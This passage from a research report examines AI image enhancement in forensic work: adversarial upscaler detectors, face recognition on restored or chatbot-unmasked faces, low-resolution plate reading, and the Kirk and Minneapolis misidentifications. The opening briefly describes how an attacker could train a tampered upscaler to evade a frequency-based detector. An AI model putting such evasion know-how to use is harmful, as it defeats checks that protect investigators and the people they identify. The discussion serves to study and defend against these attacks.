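Detectors look for signs that an attack has happened. Reid and colleagues built one for AdvSR that examines how an upscaled image's energy is spread from coarse shapes to the finest detail. It needs only the image, not access to the classifier the attacker wanted to mislead. When they trained and tested it on the same type of upscaler, it correctly sorted 84.5 percent of images for SRCNN, 97.0 percent for EDSR and 96.2 percent for SwinIR.

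Because the detector classifies each image separately, a laboratory could run it on a hundred outputs from one model and look at the proportion it flags. Occasional errors would then matter much less, but this wouldn't help with a type of model the detector hadn't been trained on. When Reid and colleagues trained the detector only on EDSR and SwinIR, it labelled every attacked SRCNN image as clean. Altered EDSR and SwinIR models increase the energy in the finest detail, while the altered SRCNN mostly reduces it.

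Reid and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knew about the detector. Such an attacker could train the upscaler to keep its fine detail looking normal. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues, from the same laboratory, had already said that controlling an image's frequencies could make AdvSR harder to notice.

Certified methods give guarantees that hold even if the attacker knows the whole method. A common one, randomised smoothing, runs a model on many copies of the input with random noise added and combines the results. A mathematical proof then gives a limit on how far any perturbation below a certain size can move the combined result. *FS-IQA* (2025) applies randomised smoothing to image quality scores, and *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) applies it to a small task involving rotated handwritten digits. Neither paper certifies an upscaler,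 which outputs millions of pixel values instead of one number.

Even a certified upscaler could be wrong. The certificate would show that an attacker can't change the output much, but the output might contain a false digit even without an attack.

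## Searching for a face with an enhanced image

A laboratory that has tested an upscaler may want to search a database of known people using the enhanced faces. Enhancement has improved face recognition in some experiments and harmed it in others. The risk is greatest when software fills in part of a face the camera never recorded. In one such test, about half of the completed faces failed to match the person shown at a setting strict enough for a large database.

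### From a face to a candidate list

A recogniser first finds the face in the picture, the step that Huang and colleagues disrupted with altered footage. It then rotates and scales the face so that the eyes are in a standard position. A neural network converts the result into a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 512 numbers in ArcFace, a widely used recogniser. None of them is simply a measurement of the width of the nose or the colour of the eyes. Developers train the network so that two photographs of the same person give similar embeddings and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones.

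To compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$, the system usually computes their cosine similarity:

$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, each treated as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space. The score is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Identification*, Cooper and Farid (2026) measured typical ArcFace scores on ordinary photographs. Pairs of pictures of the same person averaged 0.71, an angle of about 45 degrees. Pairs showing different people of the same gender and race averaged 0.04, almost a right angle.

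In a search, the system scores how similar the submitted face is to each face in the database. The candidate list may include every face that scores above a threshold, or a fixed number of the closest faces regardless of their scores. A system that returns a fixed number fills the list even if the person is not in the database. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

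Small faces give the network little detail. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) cites advice from the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), the US forensic standards body, that face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes. OSAC adds that 64 may be enough only in ideal conditions. A fourfold upscaler can turn 16 pixels between the eyes into 64, but the camera recorded only 16.

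### How enhancement can favour the wrong person

Suppose, in a simplified two-dimensional space, that a blurred face's embedding lies between those of the right person's photograph and a stranger's, 40 degrees from the first and 50 degrees from the second. The cosine similarity scores are 0.77 and 0.64, so the right person ranks first. If enhancement turns the blurred face's embedding 10 degrees towards the stranger's, the scores swap and the stranger ranks first. A large database contains many strangers in many directions, so a shift away from the right person will often bring the face closer to somebody else.

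Enhancement can cause such a shift because the recogniser cannot distinguish recorded detail from hallucinated detail. A crisp eyelid affects the embedding whether the camera recorded it or the upscaler added it based on its training photographs.

As with number plates, enhancement can help a recogniser that was trained mainly on sharp images. In *PartDiff* (2023), researchers shrank web photographs of faces from 112 to 28 pixels on each side and enlarged them again. The face recogniser ArcFace was 99.4 percent accurate on the originals, 88.7 percent on bicubic enlargements and 91.0 percent on the output of the best upscalers. They therefore recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy lost in shrinking.

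*Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (2018) found that upscaling genuine surveillance images often made recognition slightly worse. The paper's suggested reasons include that the upscalers were trained on web photographs, which look quite different from surveillance faces, and that this training rewarded pixel accuracy.

*The Effects of AI-Driven Face Restoration on Forensic Face Recognition* (2024) tested four commercial photo-repair tools, including Topaz Photo AI, with three commercial face recognisers. The researchers blurred 100 portraits, repaired them and compared the results with the originals. The repaired faces looked clearer but generally scored lower against the originals than the blurred ones did. Because each image was compared with the same photograph it was made from, the experiment doesn't show how often a database search would return the wrong person.

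In *An Investigation into the Impact of AI-Powered Image Enhancement*, Norman and Farid (2024) examined whether AI enhancement could restore degraded faces while preserving identity. They reported in a later paper that deblurring and upscaling had failed to improve recognition when applied indiscriminately.

### Correcting pose and restoring detail

*Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (Norman and Farid, 2025) used line-ups of six faces. For each photograph of a person, the line-up contained a second photograph of that person and the five photographs of other people most similar to the first. The recogniser succeeded if it ranked the second photograph of the same person highest, which would happen one time in six by chance.

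Norman, Agarwal and Farid introduced this deliberately hard test in *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023), where ArcFace scored 82.7 percent and FaceNet, an older recogniser, scored 73.1 percent. Both had scored between 95 and 99 percent on earlier tests.

The 2025 experiments combined two kinds of processing, pose correction and restoration. Pose correction turns a face towards the camera, which means inventing whatever was out of view. CFR-GAN does this with a generative adversarial network, which also removes objects covering the face, while NextFace builds a three-dimensional model of the head. Restoration sharpens the features without turning the head. Norman and Farid did this with CodeFormer, which rebuilds a damaged face from a learned "codebook" of 1,024 entries. They shrank the final faces back to 160 by 160 pixels, the size of the original crops, so the experiment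 tested the effect of added detail more than that of added pixels.

| Processing of every line-up | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 76.9% |
| Pose correction with CFR-GAN | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| Pose correction with NextFace | 43.4% | 25.0% |
| NextFace, then restoration with CodeFormer | 56.6% | 46.4% |
| CFR-GAN, then restoration with CodeFormer | 77.8% | 68.7% |

For the last row, the paper gives slightly different starting accuracies of 89.5 percent for ArcFace and 73.0 percent for FaceNet. Every combination lowered accuracy. CodeFormer recovered some of the accuracy lost with NextFace, but when used after CFR-GAN it improved only FaceNet's accuracy.

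The FaceNet results show how processing can rescue many searches and still do harm overall. It corrected 42.1 percent of the line-ups that FaceNet had previously got wrong, but spoiled 21.5 percent of those it had got right. There were far more right answers to spoil:

$$73.0 - (73.0\times0.215) + (27.0\times0.421) = 68.7\%$$

For ArcFace, the same processing corrected 31.9 percent of failures, which adds about 3.3 percentage points to accuracy. Accuracy ended at 77.8 percent, so the processing must also have turned about 17 percent of successes into failures. Norman and Farid write that 60 percent of successes failed after processing, but that would have left accuracy near 39 percent.

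It would obviously be better to process only the images that need it. Norman and Farid trained a classifier to predict which line-ups would fail, and they report that selective processing raised ArcFace's accuracy to 92.8 percent. That figure appears too high for the classifier they built. It is the result of applying the 31.9 percent success rate to every failure, without touching any success:

$$89.5 + (10.5\times0.319) = 92.8\%$$

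For FaceNet, Norman and Farid describe the equivalent figure, 84.4 percent, as the result of restoring only the images that were true failures. Only someone who already knew the right answers could select those images.

Their classifier found 51.8 percent of ArcFace's failures. Processing corrected 221, or 7 percent, of the 3,178 failures it found in the test. The expected gain is about $10.5\times0.518\times0.070=0.4$ percentage points, before subtracting any harm. The classifier also flagged 292 correct line-ups, and processing made 31 of them wrong. Selective processing may still be worthwhile, but based on these counts, accuracy would probably be just under 90 percent.

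The setup differed from a police search in two other ways. Norman and Farid processed the faces in the line-up rather than the submitted photograph, which an investigator would normally enhance. Every line-up also contained the right person, so the recogniser was never tested on a search with no correct match. The photographs came from the web and were mostly of celebrities.

### When a chatbot completes a face

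Inpainting means filling in a missing part of a picture. If a mask covers somebody's mouth, the software has no pixels of the mouth to enlarge, so it can only generate a mouth that suits the visible part of the face. In 2026, online sleuths searched with such pictures and so misidentified the newspaper publisher Steve Grove as a masked federal agent.

To test this use of chatbots, Cooper and Farid removed the lower half of 400 face photographs and had ChatGPT and Gemini complete them. Grok completed 80 of the faces. They compared each completed face with the original photograph. The average ArcFace similarity score was 0.34 for ChatGPT, 0.52 for Gemini and 0.51 for Grok, all well below the 0.71 for two ordinary photographs of one person. The comparison favored the completed faces, because they kept the eyes, pose and lighting of the original. But a real mask often reveals some of the jaw's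 shape, which these half-faces did not.

The second test was closer to a real case. It used press photographs of 91 US senators in pandemic masks and compared the models' unmasked versions with the senators' official portraits. ChatGPT averaged 0.41 and Gemini 0.38. These results may overstate the models' ability, because the models may have seen many pictures of the senators during training. A stranger's face from a street camera would probably be harder to reconstruct.

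The tools also performed unevenly across groups. In the first test, women's completed faces scored lower than men's with both ChatGPT and Gemini, and Gemini did worse on East Asian faces than on others. Cooper and Farid do not know whether the cause is the training data or how much the upper half of a face reveals.

### Searching ten million faces

A threshold that works for checking two photographs can be far too loose for a database. If the false match rate is $p$ and the database contains $N$ other people, the search should return about $Np$ strangers. For ten million people and a rate of one in a million, that is

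$$10{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}=10$$

Cooper and Farid's results for the senators show how often such a search would miss the right person. In the table below, the lower figure in each range is for AdaFace, a newer recogniser, and the higher is for ArcFace.

| False match rate | Strangers returned from ten million | Completed faces that fail to match their owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 6–8% |
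| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 14–17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 23–29% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 34–41% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 45–52% |

If the right person is in the database, a search at the strictest setting would return about ten strangers and have roughly an even chance of also returning that person. With no other information about the candidates, each would have about a 5 percent chance of being the right one (0.5 divided by 10.5). If the right person is not in the database, the search would still return about ten strangers.

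Loosening the threshold soon makes the list unmanageable. Cutting the misses to about a third would mean checking a hundred strangers, and cutting them to about 7 percent would mean checking a hundred thousand. This trade-off does not arise with ordinary photographs, where the estimated miss rate for two pictures of the same person was below 0.005 percent at the one-in-a-million threshold.

The one-in-a-million figures are estimates, because Cooper and Farid fitted a bell curve to the scores for pairs of different people and read the thresholds from its far end. If their 400 faces split evenly by gender and race, there were only about 9,800 pairs within the same group, too few to measure a one-in-a-million rate directly. A real database contains relatives and lookalikes, who could make high scores more common than the curve predicts.

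The thresholds also came from ordinary photographs, and nobody measured how often a completed face matches a stranger. If a chatbot tends to give people similar mouths and chins, its faces could match strangers more often than real photographs do, and the list could be longer than ten.

### Different runs, different candidates

Cooper and Farid also had ChatGPT remove the mask from the same senator 100 times. The scores against the senator's portrait ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, with an average of 0.42. From the published averages, the threshold for a false match rate of one in a million works out at about 0.42 as well:

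$$0.04 + (4.75\times0.08) = 0.42$$

Here 0.04 is the average score for different people and 0.08 is the standard deviation. In a normal distribution, a score has a one-in-a-million chance of being more than 4.75 standard deviations above the average. Whether a search found this senator would therefore depend largely on which run the investigator used. Gemini's scores for repeated runs were lower, from 0.21 to 0.36, so none of its faces would have matched.

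The investigator could search with every version, but each search would return more of the wrong people. Ten searches could return as many as a hundred, although the lists would probably overlap. The investigator also can't pick the best version beforehand without knowing what the person really looks like. Using a second chatbot offers little reassurance, because ChatGPT's scores explained only 18 percent of the variation in Gemini's. One could easily get a face wrong that the other completed well.

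### Experiments in which enhancement helped

Several recent papers report clear improvements with tools that had at least some recorded pixels from across the whole face. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement Under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (Ugail, Alawar and colleagues, 2025), a project of Dubai Police and the University of Bradford, uses a diffusion model to restore damaged web photographs. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (dos Santos, Laroca and colleagues, 2026) presents FASR++, an upscaler that combines several pictures of one person. *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (Das, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) tests four existing tools on real CCTV faces.

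| Study | Test images | Correct before | Correct after, best tool | Treatment of false matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ugail and colleagues | Web photographs, damaged by formula | 29.1% | 84.5% | Precision at one threshold |
| dos Santos and colleagues | Surveillance photographs of 90 people, shrunk by formula | 31.1% | 52.2% | An average over all thresholds |
| Das and colleagues | Real CCTV faces of 130 people | 62.6% | 70.1% | Left to future work |

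The largest gain came on images with artificial damage, such as blur, noise and repeated compression, usually applied one kind at a time. Real footage often combines several kinds, as Ugail and colleagues acknowledge. They also describe 3,000 people and 24,000 recognition attempts, yet every success rate they list for a type of damage is a multiple of one twenty-first. For example, restoring photographs that had been shrunk and enlarged raised the rate from 0 to 71.4 percent, which matches 15 successes in 21 attempts. This pattern would be very unlikely with thousands of attempts per type. If there were really only 21, the true rate for that type could be anywhere from about 48 to 89 percent.

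The 84.5 percent figure also includes undamaged originals, which scored 100 percent before and after restoration. Without them, the listed rates average 21.1 percent before and 82.3 percent after. The improvement is still large, but the numbers are uncertain.

Dos Santos and colleagues shrank five surveillance photographs of each person eightfold and extracted an embedding from each photograph. The upscaler, FASR++, used the combined embeddings, rather than a single blurred image alone, to guide the face it produced.

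AdaFace both supplied the embeddings that guided the upscaler and scored the results. FASR++ may therefore be tuned to AdaFace, and another recogniser might benefit less. This can't explain the whole gain, because an earlier upscaler without this guidance, SDE-SR, had already raised the share of correct first choices from 31.1 to 47.1 percent. Another tool, GFP-GAN, lowered the share to 17.8 percent on these photographs, although it improved results on shrunken celebrity pictures.

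Das and colleagues used the most realistic images, filming people indoors with a security camera and taking separate reference photographs. Two ready-made tools, PiSA-SR and TSD-SR, raised accuracy from 62.6 percent to 64.8 and 64.5 percent, respectively. The larger gain amounts to only about 34 of the 1,581 test images. CodeFormer and RestoreFormer++ lowered accuracy to 57.7 and 59.5 percent.

Further training produced both the best and the worst results. TSD-SR reached 70.1 percent after the researchers trained it on sharp faces they had artificially degraded. PiSA-SR fell to 3.2 percent after training on the real CCTV faces, probably because those faces had no matching sharp versions from which the model could learn the right correction.

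The people in the test may also have appeared in the training images. Das and colleagues say they kept identities separate, but their training set covers 223 people, which is everyone in the collection. If the same people were in both sets, an upscaler could have learned the faces it later had to restore. An investigator looking for an unknown suspect would not have that advantage.

None of these experiments measured how often an enhanced face matches a stranger at a threshold suitable for searching millions of people. Choosing the closest of 90 or 130 people is much easier, and such a test normally assumes that the right person is among them. Ugail and colleagues report that the precision of accepted matches rose from 0.876 to 0.981 after restoration, so about 2 percent of the matches were still wrong. That percentage depends on how many strangers were in the comparison, so it would not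 apply to a police database. The evidence justifies testing a particular tool on a particular camera's footage, but not enhancing every face by default.

### The 2026 guidance on generative tools

The guidance on generative tools that NIST published for OSAC in January 2026 says a restored image might bring the right person into the candidate list, but it also describes several ways restoration can keep that person off the list.

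Severe image damage or an unusual head position can produce distorted features, which an examiner will normally notice. Believable but false detail is harder to spot, and the guidance warns that it can produce high match scores for the wrong people. It also warns that results vary with a tool's training photographs and may misrepresent a person's age or racial features. An image that looks good to a person may be worse for a search, because each recogniser already processes images in its own way.

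In a CCTV example from the guidance, a search with the original image returned the right person's police photograph, though with a low score. After the image was upscaled and deblurred, the right person no longer appeared in the list. Excessive sharpening had changed the shape of the mouth, and new detail and colour had appeared around the eyes and mouth. A single example can't show how common this is.

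The guidance advises extreme caution with these tools. It says any match decision must rest on the original image, which stops an examiner from treating a scar the software added, or the absence of one it removed, as evidence. In many cases, the examiner should also find that the original is too poor to support any conclusion.

### What comparing with the original cannot repair

The enhanced image determines which people are on the candidate list before an examiner turns to the original. If the enhancement has kept the right person off the list, even a careful comparison of the candidates will not identify them. The correct answer is then "none of these", which can be hard to give when the list contains ten people who all look rather like the suspect.

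Suppose an examiner working from a blurred original would wrongly accept any one of these strangers 5 percent of the time. If the decisions were independent, the chance of accepting at least one of the ten would be

$$1-0.95^{10}=40\%$$

The 5 percent is an illustration, and a trained examiner may do much better. But the search selected the strangers because they resemble the enhanced face, which resembles the original, so the original may not contain enough detail to rule them out.

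People and face recognition software also tend to make similar judgements. Lucy Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* describes research in which people who were better at recognising faces agreed more closely with the software. An examiner who finds the top candidate convincing may therefore be responding to the same resemblance that led the software to rank that person first. The examiner's agreement is still evidence, but it should count for less than an independent identification.

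A laboratory can reduce the problem by also searching with the unenhanced original and keeping both lists. In the CCTV example, this would have preserved the correct lead. Someone who appears only after enhancement may still be worth investigating, but their place on the list depends on detail that may be false. The person making the final comparison should preferably not see the enhanced face first, since it could influence what they think they see in the blur.

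## Reading number plates and other text from enhanced images

A number plate is easier to recover from poor footage than a face, because there are far fewer possible plates than faces and an investigator can look each one up in a vehicle register. But one misread character can lead investigators to the car of someone unconnected to the case. In a 2026 competition on real low-resolution plates, even the winning system misread about 18 percent of them.

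### Why one wrong character matters

A current French plate has two letters, three digits and two more letters. The letters I, O and U never appear, because they are too easy to confuse with 1, 0 and V. This leaves at most

$$23^4\times 10^3 = 279{,}841{,}000$$

possible plates. If an examiner can read everything except one digit, only ten remain. No such rule limits what a blurred face could look like.

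Checking the format won't catch most misreadings, however. Most countries' plates have no check digit, the extra digit that lets a website reject a mistyped bank card number, so a 3 misread as an 8 still gives a valid-looking plate, which may well be in use. Lima, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification and Automatic License Plate Recognition*, found that plates in police images from Brazil were more likely to start with certain letters, such as A and B, which they link to regional allocation. Misreading one of the last digits gives a plate in the same regional block, where many numbers probably belong to local cars.

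Other text offers fewer safeguards than number plates do. A shop sign usually contains ordinary words, so a text reader can use spelling to fill a gap, but it may then turn a blurred "TANK" into "BANK" because that word was more common in its training data. Spelling helps even less with a serial number or a name on a parcel, and there is often no register to check. Plate readers also learn which characters can appear where. Schirrmacher, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Probabilistic Deep Learning Methods for License Plate Recognition*, point out that this can cause problems with plates from countries missing from the training data.

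### From ten blurred frames to one reading

The XLPSR Challenge, a 2026 competition for reading French plates in very poor video, set out to discourage plausible but incorrect characters. Each sequence has ten frames, and some plates are only 12 pixels wide. Sivarama Krishnan and Sivarama Krishnan (2026), in *HAT Super-Resolution and a PARSeq+CLIP4STR Voting Ensemble*, describe an entry that works as follows:

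1. The system crops the plate from each frame and ranks the crops by sharpness, which it judges from how abruptly the brightness changes between neighbouring pixels.
2. It shifts, rotates and stretches the other crops to line up with the sharpest one, then averages them all into a single fused crop.
3. An upscaler called HAT enlarges up to six views fourfold. These are the sharpest crop, four other aligned crops and the fused crop.
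4. Two text readers, PARSeq and CLIP4STR, read the upscaled views and also the sharpest crop at its original size. They give a confidence for each character.
5. The system keeps the readings with the most common length, preferring seven characters. At each position it adds up the confidence behind each candidate, counting PARSeq's twice.
6. If the leading candidate's share is below 0.33, the system leaves that position blank. It also changes any I, O or U in a letter position to J, D or V.

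The whole process takes about 1.7 seconds per sequence on a high-end consumer graphics card.

The last replacement makes sense in a competition, but it could hide a useful warning from an investigator. If the readers output an "I" where none can occur, they have misread the character, and it could be a T or an L as easily as a J. The votes are also less independent than they look, because all six views come from the same ten frames, the fused view contains the others, and the same upscaler processed every one.

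### Reading with and without upscaling

Sivarama Krishnan and Sivarama Krishnan tested several versions of their system on the competition's public validation set:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Two readers, no upscaling | 7.27 |
| PARSeq alone, with upscaling | 9.27 |
| Two readers, with upscaling | 9.58 |
| The same, with PARSeq's vote doubled | 9.62 |
| The same, forced to follow the plate format | 9.51 |
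| PARSeq's vote doubled, with blanks allowed | 9.73 |

The reported gain of 2.00 from upscaling compares one reader with upscaling to two readers without it. With two readers in both cases, the gain is 2.31. Allowing blanks added only 0.11. Strict format rules lowered the score because they removed some correct readings of unusual plates.

The scores don't show how many plates the system read correctly. The paper gives 10 as the maximum without explaining how the scale relates to the competition's points. It can't be a simple rescaling, because the system left about 0.4 characters per plate blank, and on a seven-character plate that alone would cost

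$$\frac{0.4\times2}{14}\times10 \approx 0.57$$

and bring the maximum below 9.5.

A larger competition counted a reading as correct only if every character on the plate was right. For *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition*, Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) filmed passing vehicles in Curitiba, Brazil. They used the five frames in which each vehicle was farthest away as the test images and got the true plate from the frames in which it was nearest, so the test images were poor as filmed, not artificially shrunk.

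The winning team read 82.13 percent of the 3,000 test plates correctly and got about 536 wrong. The average over all 99 teams was 61.3 percent, or about 65 percent without the six teams that scored at or near zero. This is clear progress on earlier accuracy, which Laroca and colleagues put at no more than 50 to 60 percent on real low-quality plates. The previous year's best result with upscaling and voting, on footage from the same camera, was 44.7 percent, but the test plates were different, so the figures are not directly comparable. Half of the competition's training images also came from the same camera pointing in the same direction as in the test, an advantage that a police laboratory would rarely have with footage from a shop's camera.

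It is hard to tell how much upscaling contributed. The winners trained an upscaler and a text reader together, so that the upscaler learned to produce readable characters as well as accurate pixels. The third-placed team read the small images without a separate upscaling step and scored 80.17 percent, only 59 plates behind the winners. The two systems also differed in many other ways. The best entries all made good use of all five frames.

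Upscaling may have mattered more in the French test partly because of the training data. The third-placed team could train its readers on 20,000 sets of real small plates. Sivarama Krishnan and Sivarama Krishnan had 39 real sequences and relied mostly on synthetic plates, so their readers may have had more to gain from upscaling. The French plates were also extremely small.

Gong and Liu (2026), in *LP-LLM*, argue against upscaling images before reading them. They say that training an upscaler for pixel accuracy doesn't serve character recognition, and that its artefacts cause further reading errors. Joint training, as in the winning entry, answers part of this objection. Schirrmacher and colleagues had earlier trained one network to upscale and read from the same early features. Its reading component never received the upscaled picture, so false strokes in that picture could not cause misreadings.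 They report that combining the tasks more than doubled recognition performance on synthetic plates.

Wojcik, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *LPLC*, tried three upscalers on plates from Brazilian traffic cameras and found that enhancement could also ruin images that were already legible. In a follow-up with images from more than 700 cameras, Wojcik, Machoski and colleagues (2026), in *LPLCv2*, judged plate upscaling not yet reliable enough for safety-critical use, partly because the models often fail on footage from a different source.

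Their alternative is to sort plates by legibility, read the good ones directly, upscale only the poor ones and discard the hopeless ones. The best text reader in the 2025 study got more than 90 percent of good plates entirely right but only 72 percent of poor ones. It is hard to decide which plates are hopeless. The 2025 collection had 1,604 plates labelled illegible, and the researchers later moved 787 of them to "poor" after text-reading software produced readings they could confirm. Software can therefore read some plates that people have labelled illegible, which is a good reason to use it for leads.

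### When to leave a character blank

Under the XLPSR Challenge's *Rules & Registration*, a correct character earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1 and a blank scores 0. If a system has a probability $p$ of being right about a character, its expected score for answering is

$$2p-(1-p)=3p-1$$

This is above zero whenever $p$ is greater than one third, which is why the French system leaves a position blank below 0.33. Under this rule, a system with 34 percent confidence in each of seven characters should answer all of them, even though it would get the whole plate right only about once in 1,900 attempts if the errors were independent.

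The penalty for a wrong character is also small for police work. If the true plate is NH898KV, the partial reading NH898K_ earns 12 points and leaves 23 possible plates. The wrong reading NH898KX earns 11 and points to a different car. The organisers' page lists the second score as 12, apparently by mistake.

More generally, if a right answer gains $G$ and a wrong one costs $L$, answering is worthwhile when

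$$p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If an error costs nine times what a right answer gains, the threshold is $9/(1+9)$, or 90 percent. That may still be too low if officers will stop the car at gunpoint, and needlessly high if they will only look through more footage for the same vehicle. Applied to the Brazilian competition, with 1 point for each correct plate and −9 for each wrong one, the winner's total would be

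$$2{,}464-(9\times536)=-2{,}360$$

A system that left all 3,000 plates blank would score zero and come first. The actual winner could beat that score by answering only when it was likely to be right, but it would need a reliable measure of confidence for each plate.

That measure has to cover the whole plate, because a single wrong character is enough to lead to the wrong car. If each of seven characters is 95 percent certain and the errors are independent, the chance that all seven are right is

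$$0.95^7\approx0.70$$

If errors were independent, each character on a seven-character plate would have to be about 98.5 percent certain for the whole plate to be 90 percent certain. In practice, errors are rarely independent, because the same blur affects neighbouring characters. If each character is 95 percent certain, the certainty for the whole plate could be anywhere from 65 percent, if no two errors ever occur together, to 95 percent, if they always do. A laboratory should therefore measure whole-plate accuracy on its own test footage instead of multiplying the software's percentages for each character.

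### Confident mistakes

A confidence threshold works only if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 90 percent of readings given 90 percent confidence are right. Wojcik, Lima and colleagues observed that text-recognition systems often give wrong answers with high confidence, particularly when all but one or two characters on a plate are clear. A person may be less inclined to question such a reading because most of the plate is legible.

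Laroca and colleagues measured the gap between each team's average confidence in its right readings and in its wrong ones, but they didn't count confident mistakes. The winner's gap was 6.67 percentage points. If its right readings averaged 97 percent confidence, its wrong ones averaged about 90 percent, and many of them would pass a 90 percent threshold. The third-placed team's gap was only 2.38 points. The team in seventeenth place had a gap of 22.80 points and read 77.30 percent of the plates correctly, so an investigator who can accept leaving low-confidence plates unread might well prefer it to the winner. The investigator would first need to see the individual results, because an average gap doesn't show how far the two sets of scores overlap.

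Another approach is to run a plate reader several times and treat a large spread between its answers as a warning. Schirrmacher and colleagues ran one five times while randomly switching off parts of the network, then scored how well the spread separated wrong characters from right ones, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is guessing. On mildly damaged plates with one type of noise, the score was around 0.96. On badly damaged plates, it fell to between 0.59 and 0.72, depending on the damage. The warning is therefore least reliable on plates too damaged for an investigator to check by eye.

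### Reporting candidates instead of one answer

An examiner can keep the uncertainty visible by listing the candidates for each position, along with the number of frames that support each one. An invented French example might look like this:

| Position | Candidates | Support in ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | 10 |
| 2 | D or Q | 6 and 4 |
| 3 | 3 or 8 | 5 and 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 9, with one blank |
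| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | K | 8, with two blanks |
| 7 | V, W or Y | 4, 3 and 3 |

This gives $2\times2\times3=12$ possible plates. The report should also note which characters are visible without upscaling. Agreement between frames is stronger evidence when the car's distance or angle changed between them. The frame in which the car was closest to the camera may be readable without enhancement.

The investigator can then look up all twelve plates and compare the registered vehicles with the one in the footage. Lima and colleagues propose using colour, make and model in this way to catch misread plates. According to *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026), these features are also much harder to change than a plate. If the plate is registered to a different model from the one in the picture, either the reading is wrong or the car was carrying a false plate, and the investigator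 can't determine which from the register.

The comparison can reject the right car or accept the wrong one. In earlier work by Lima and colleagues, the best software named a vehicle's colour correctly in only 66.2 percent of surveillance images, so a strict colour filter based on it would reject the right car about a third of the time. More than a fifth of the images in their newer collection were taken at night, mostly in infrared, which makes colour hard to judge. Some models also look alike because manufacturers build them on the same platform.

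Several cars may fit as well. Suppose all twelve plates are in use and 5 percent of cars match the description. Even if the right car is on the list, the chance that at least one of the other eleven also matches is

$$1-0.95^{11}\approx43\%$$

If the right plate is missing from the list, there is still a 46 percent chance that at least one listed plate will match somebody else's car. If two digits and a letter were completely unreadable, there would be 2,300 possible plates and about 115 matching cars.

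Trying one reading after another until one matches the register carries the same risk. Wojcik, Lima and colleagues checked doubtful labels in their collection by looking up the vehicle, revising the reading if it didn't match, and trying again up to four times. Their plates were mostly readable, so false matches were probably rare. With a badly blurred plate and the same 5 percent of matching cars, four wrong guesses would produce at least one false match about 19 percent of the time. A report should therefore include every plate the investigator looked up, not just the one that matched.

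The biggest risk is that the person reading the plate already knows the suspect's number. An examiner who accepts "Q" as a candidate because the suspect's plate has a Q has produced a match that means very little. A match is strong evidence if the examiner listed twelve candidates without knowing the number, because twelve plates are only about one in 23 million of the possible French ones. But even that match adds nothing if the police found the suspect by searching the register for those twelve plates, since anyone they found that way would have matched. The examiner should therefore fix the list of candidates before learning the suspect's number, and the case file should record whether the police first suspected that person before or after the search.

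## Showing enhanced images to investigators, witnesses and the public

An examiner who can't tell whether a character is "D" or "Q" can write down both, but an enhanced image of a face shows only one person, even if many others would have fitted the recording. In 2025 and 2026, enhanced images led people to doubt an arrest and probably helped turn a crowd against a newspaper publisher who had nothing to do with a shooting. News reports and fact-checks attribute these cases to errors and careless use, and none mentions a technical attack on the footage or the tool.

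### The Kirk photographs

On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. The next day the FBI published stills from a security camera and asked for help identifying a "person of interest". DW's *Fact check* (2025) counted six stills from before the arrest. Only one showed the face from the front, and the man was wearing a cap and sunglasses.

Users of X uploaded the FBI's photos of the suspect in the Charlie Kirk shooting to the chatbot Grok and asked it to enhance them. According to PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter*, Grok generated a different person. It also turned the flag on the suspect's shirt into a white patch with random shapes. The version DW examined added a watch to the man and a person in black trousers behind him. FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*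 pointed out that another fake gave him black shoelaces, though they look white in the FBI's photo. The software changed his shirt and shoes, which may have been the best clues for anyone who knew him because so little of his face was visible.

On 11 September, with the gunman still at large, the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah posted one of these pictures on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect". Users shared the post more than 1,000 times. The office later added a note that the photo appeared to be AI-enhanced but refused to take it down, telling a commenter that government agencies are discouraged from deleting posts.

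The authorities released the mugshot of the arrested man, Tyler Robinson, on 12 September. People on TikTok and X compared it with a face generated by Grok and wrongly cited the differences in the mouth, chin and nose as evidence that the police had the wrong man.

### The unmasked agent in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026, a masked agent of the US immigration agency ICE shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. X users gave Grok screenshots from a witness's video and asked it to remove the mask. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found a post from the same day in which a user shared the invented face and asked whether anyone had seen the man.

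That evening the picture began to circulate with the name Steve Grove. By the next morning people online were attacking at least two men with that name, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). One was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. Misbar (2026), another fact-checking site, quotes a post urging people to find his address, and writes that thousands more posts followed. The other, Steven Grove, owned a gun shop in Missouri. He told a local newspaper that he never goes by "Steve", doesn't work for ICE and has twenty inches of hair. His attackers had probably searched for the name without comparing faces, so debunking the picture alone would not have protected him. NPR and the Star Tribune identified the agent as Jonathan Ross.

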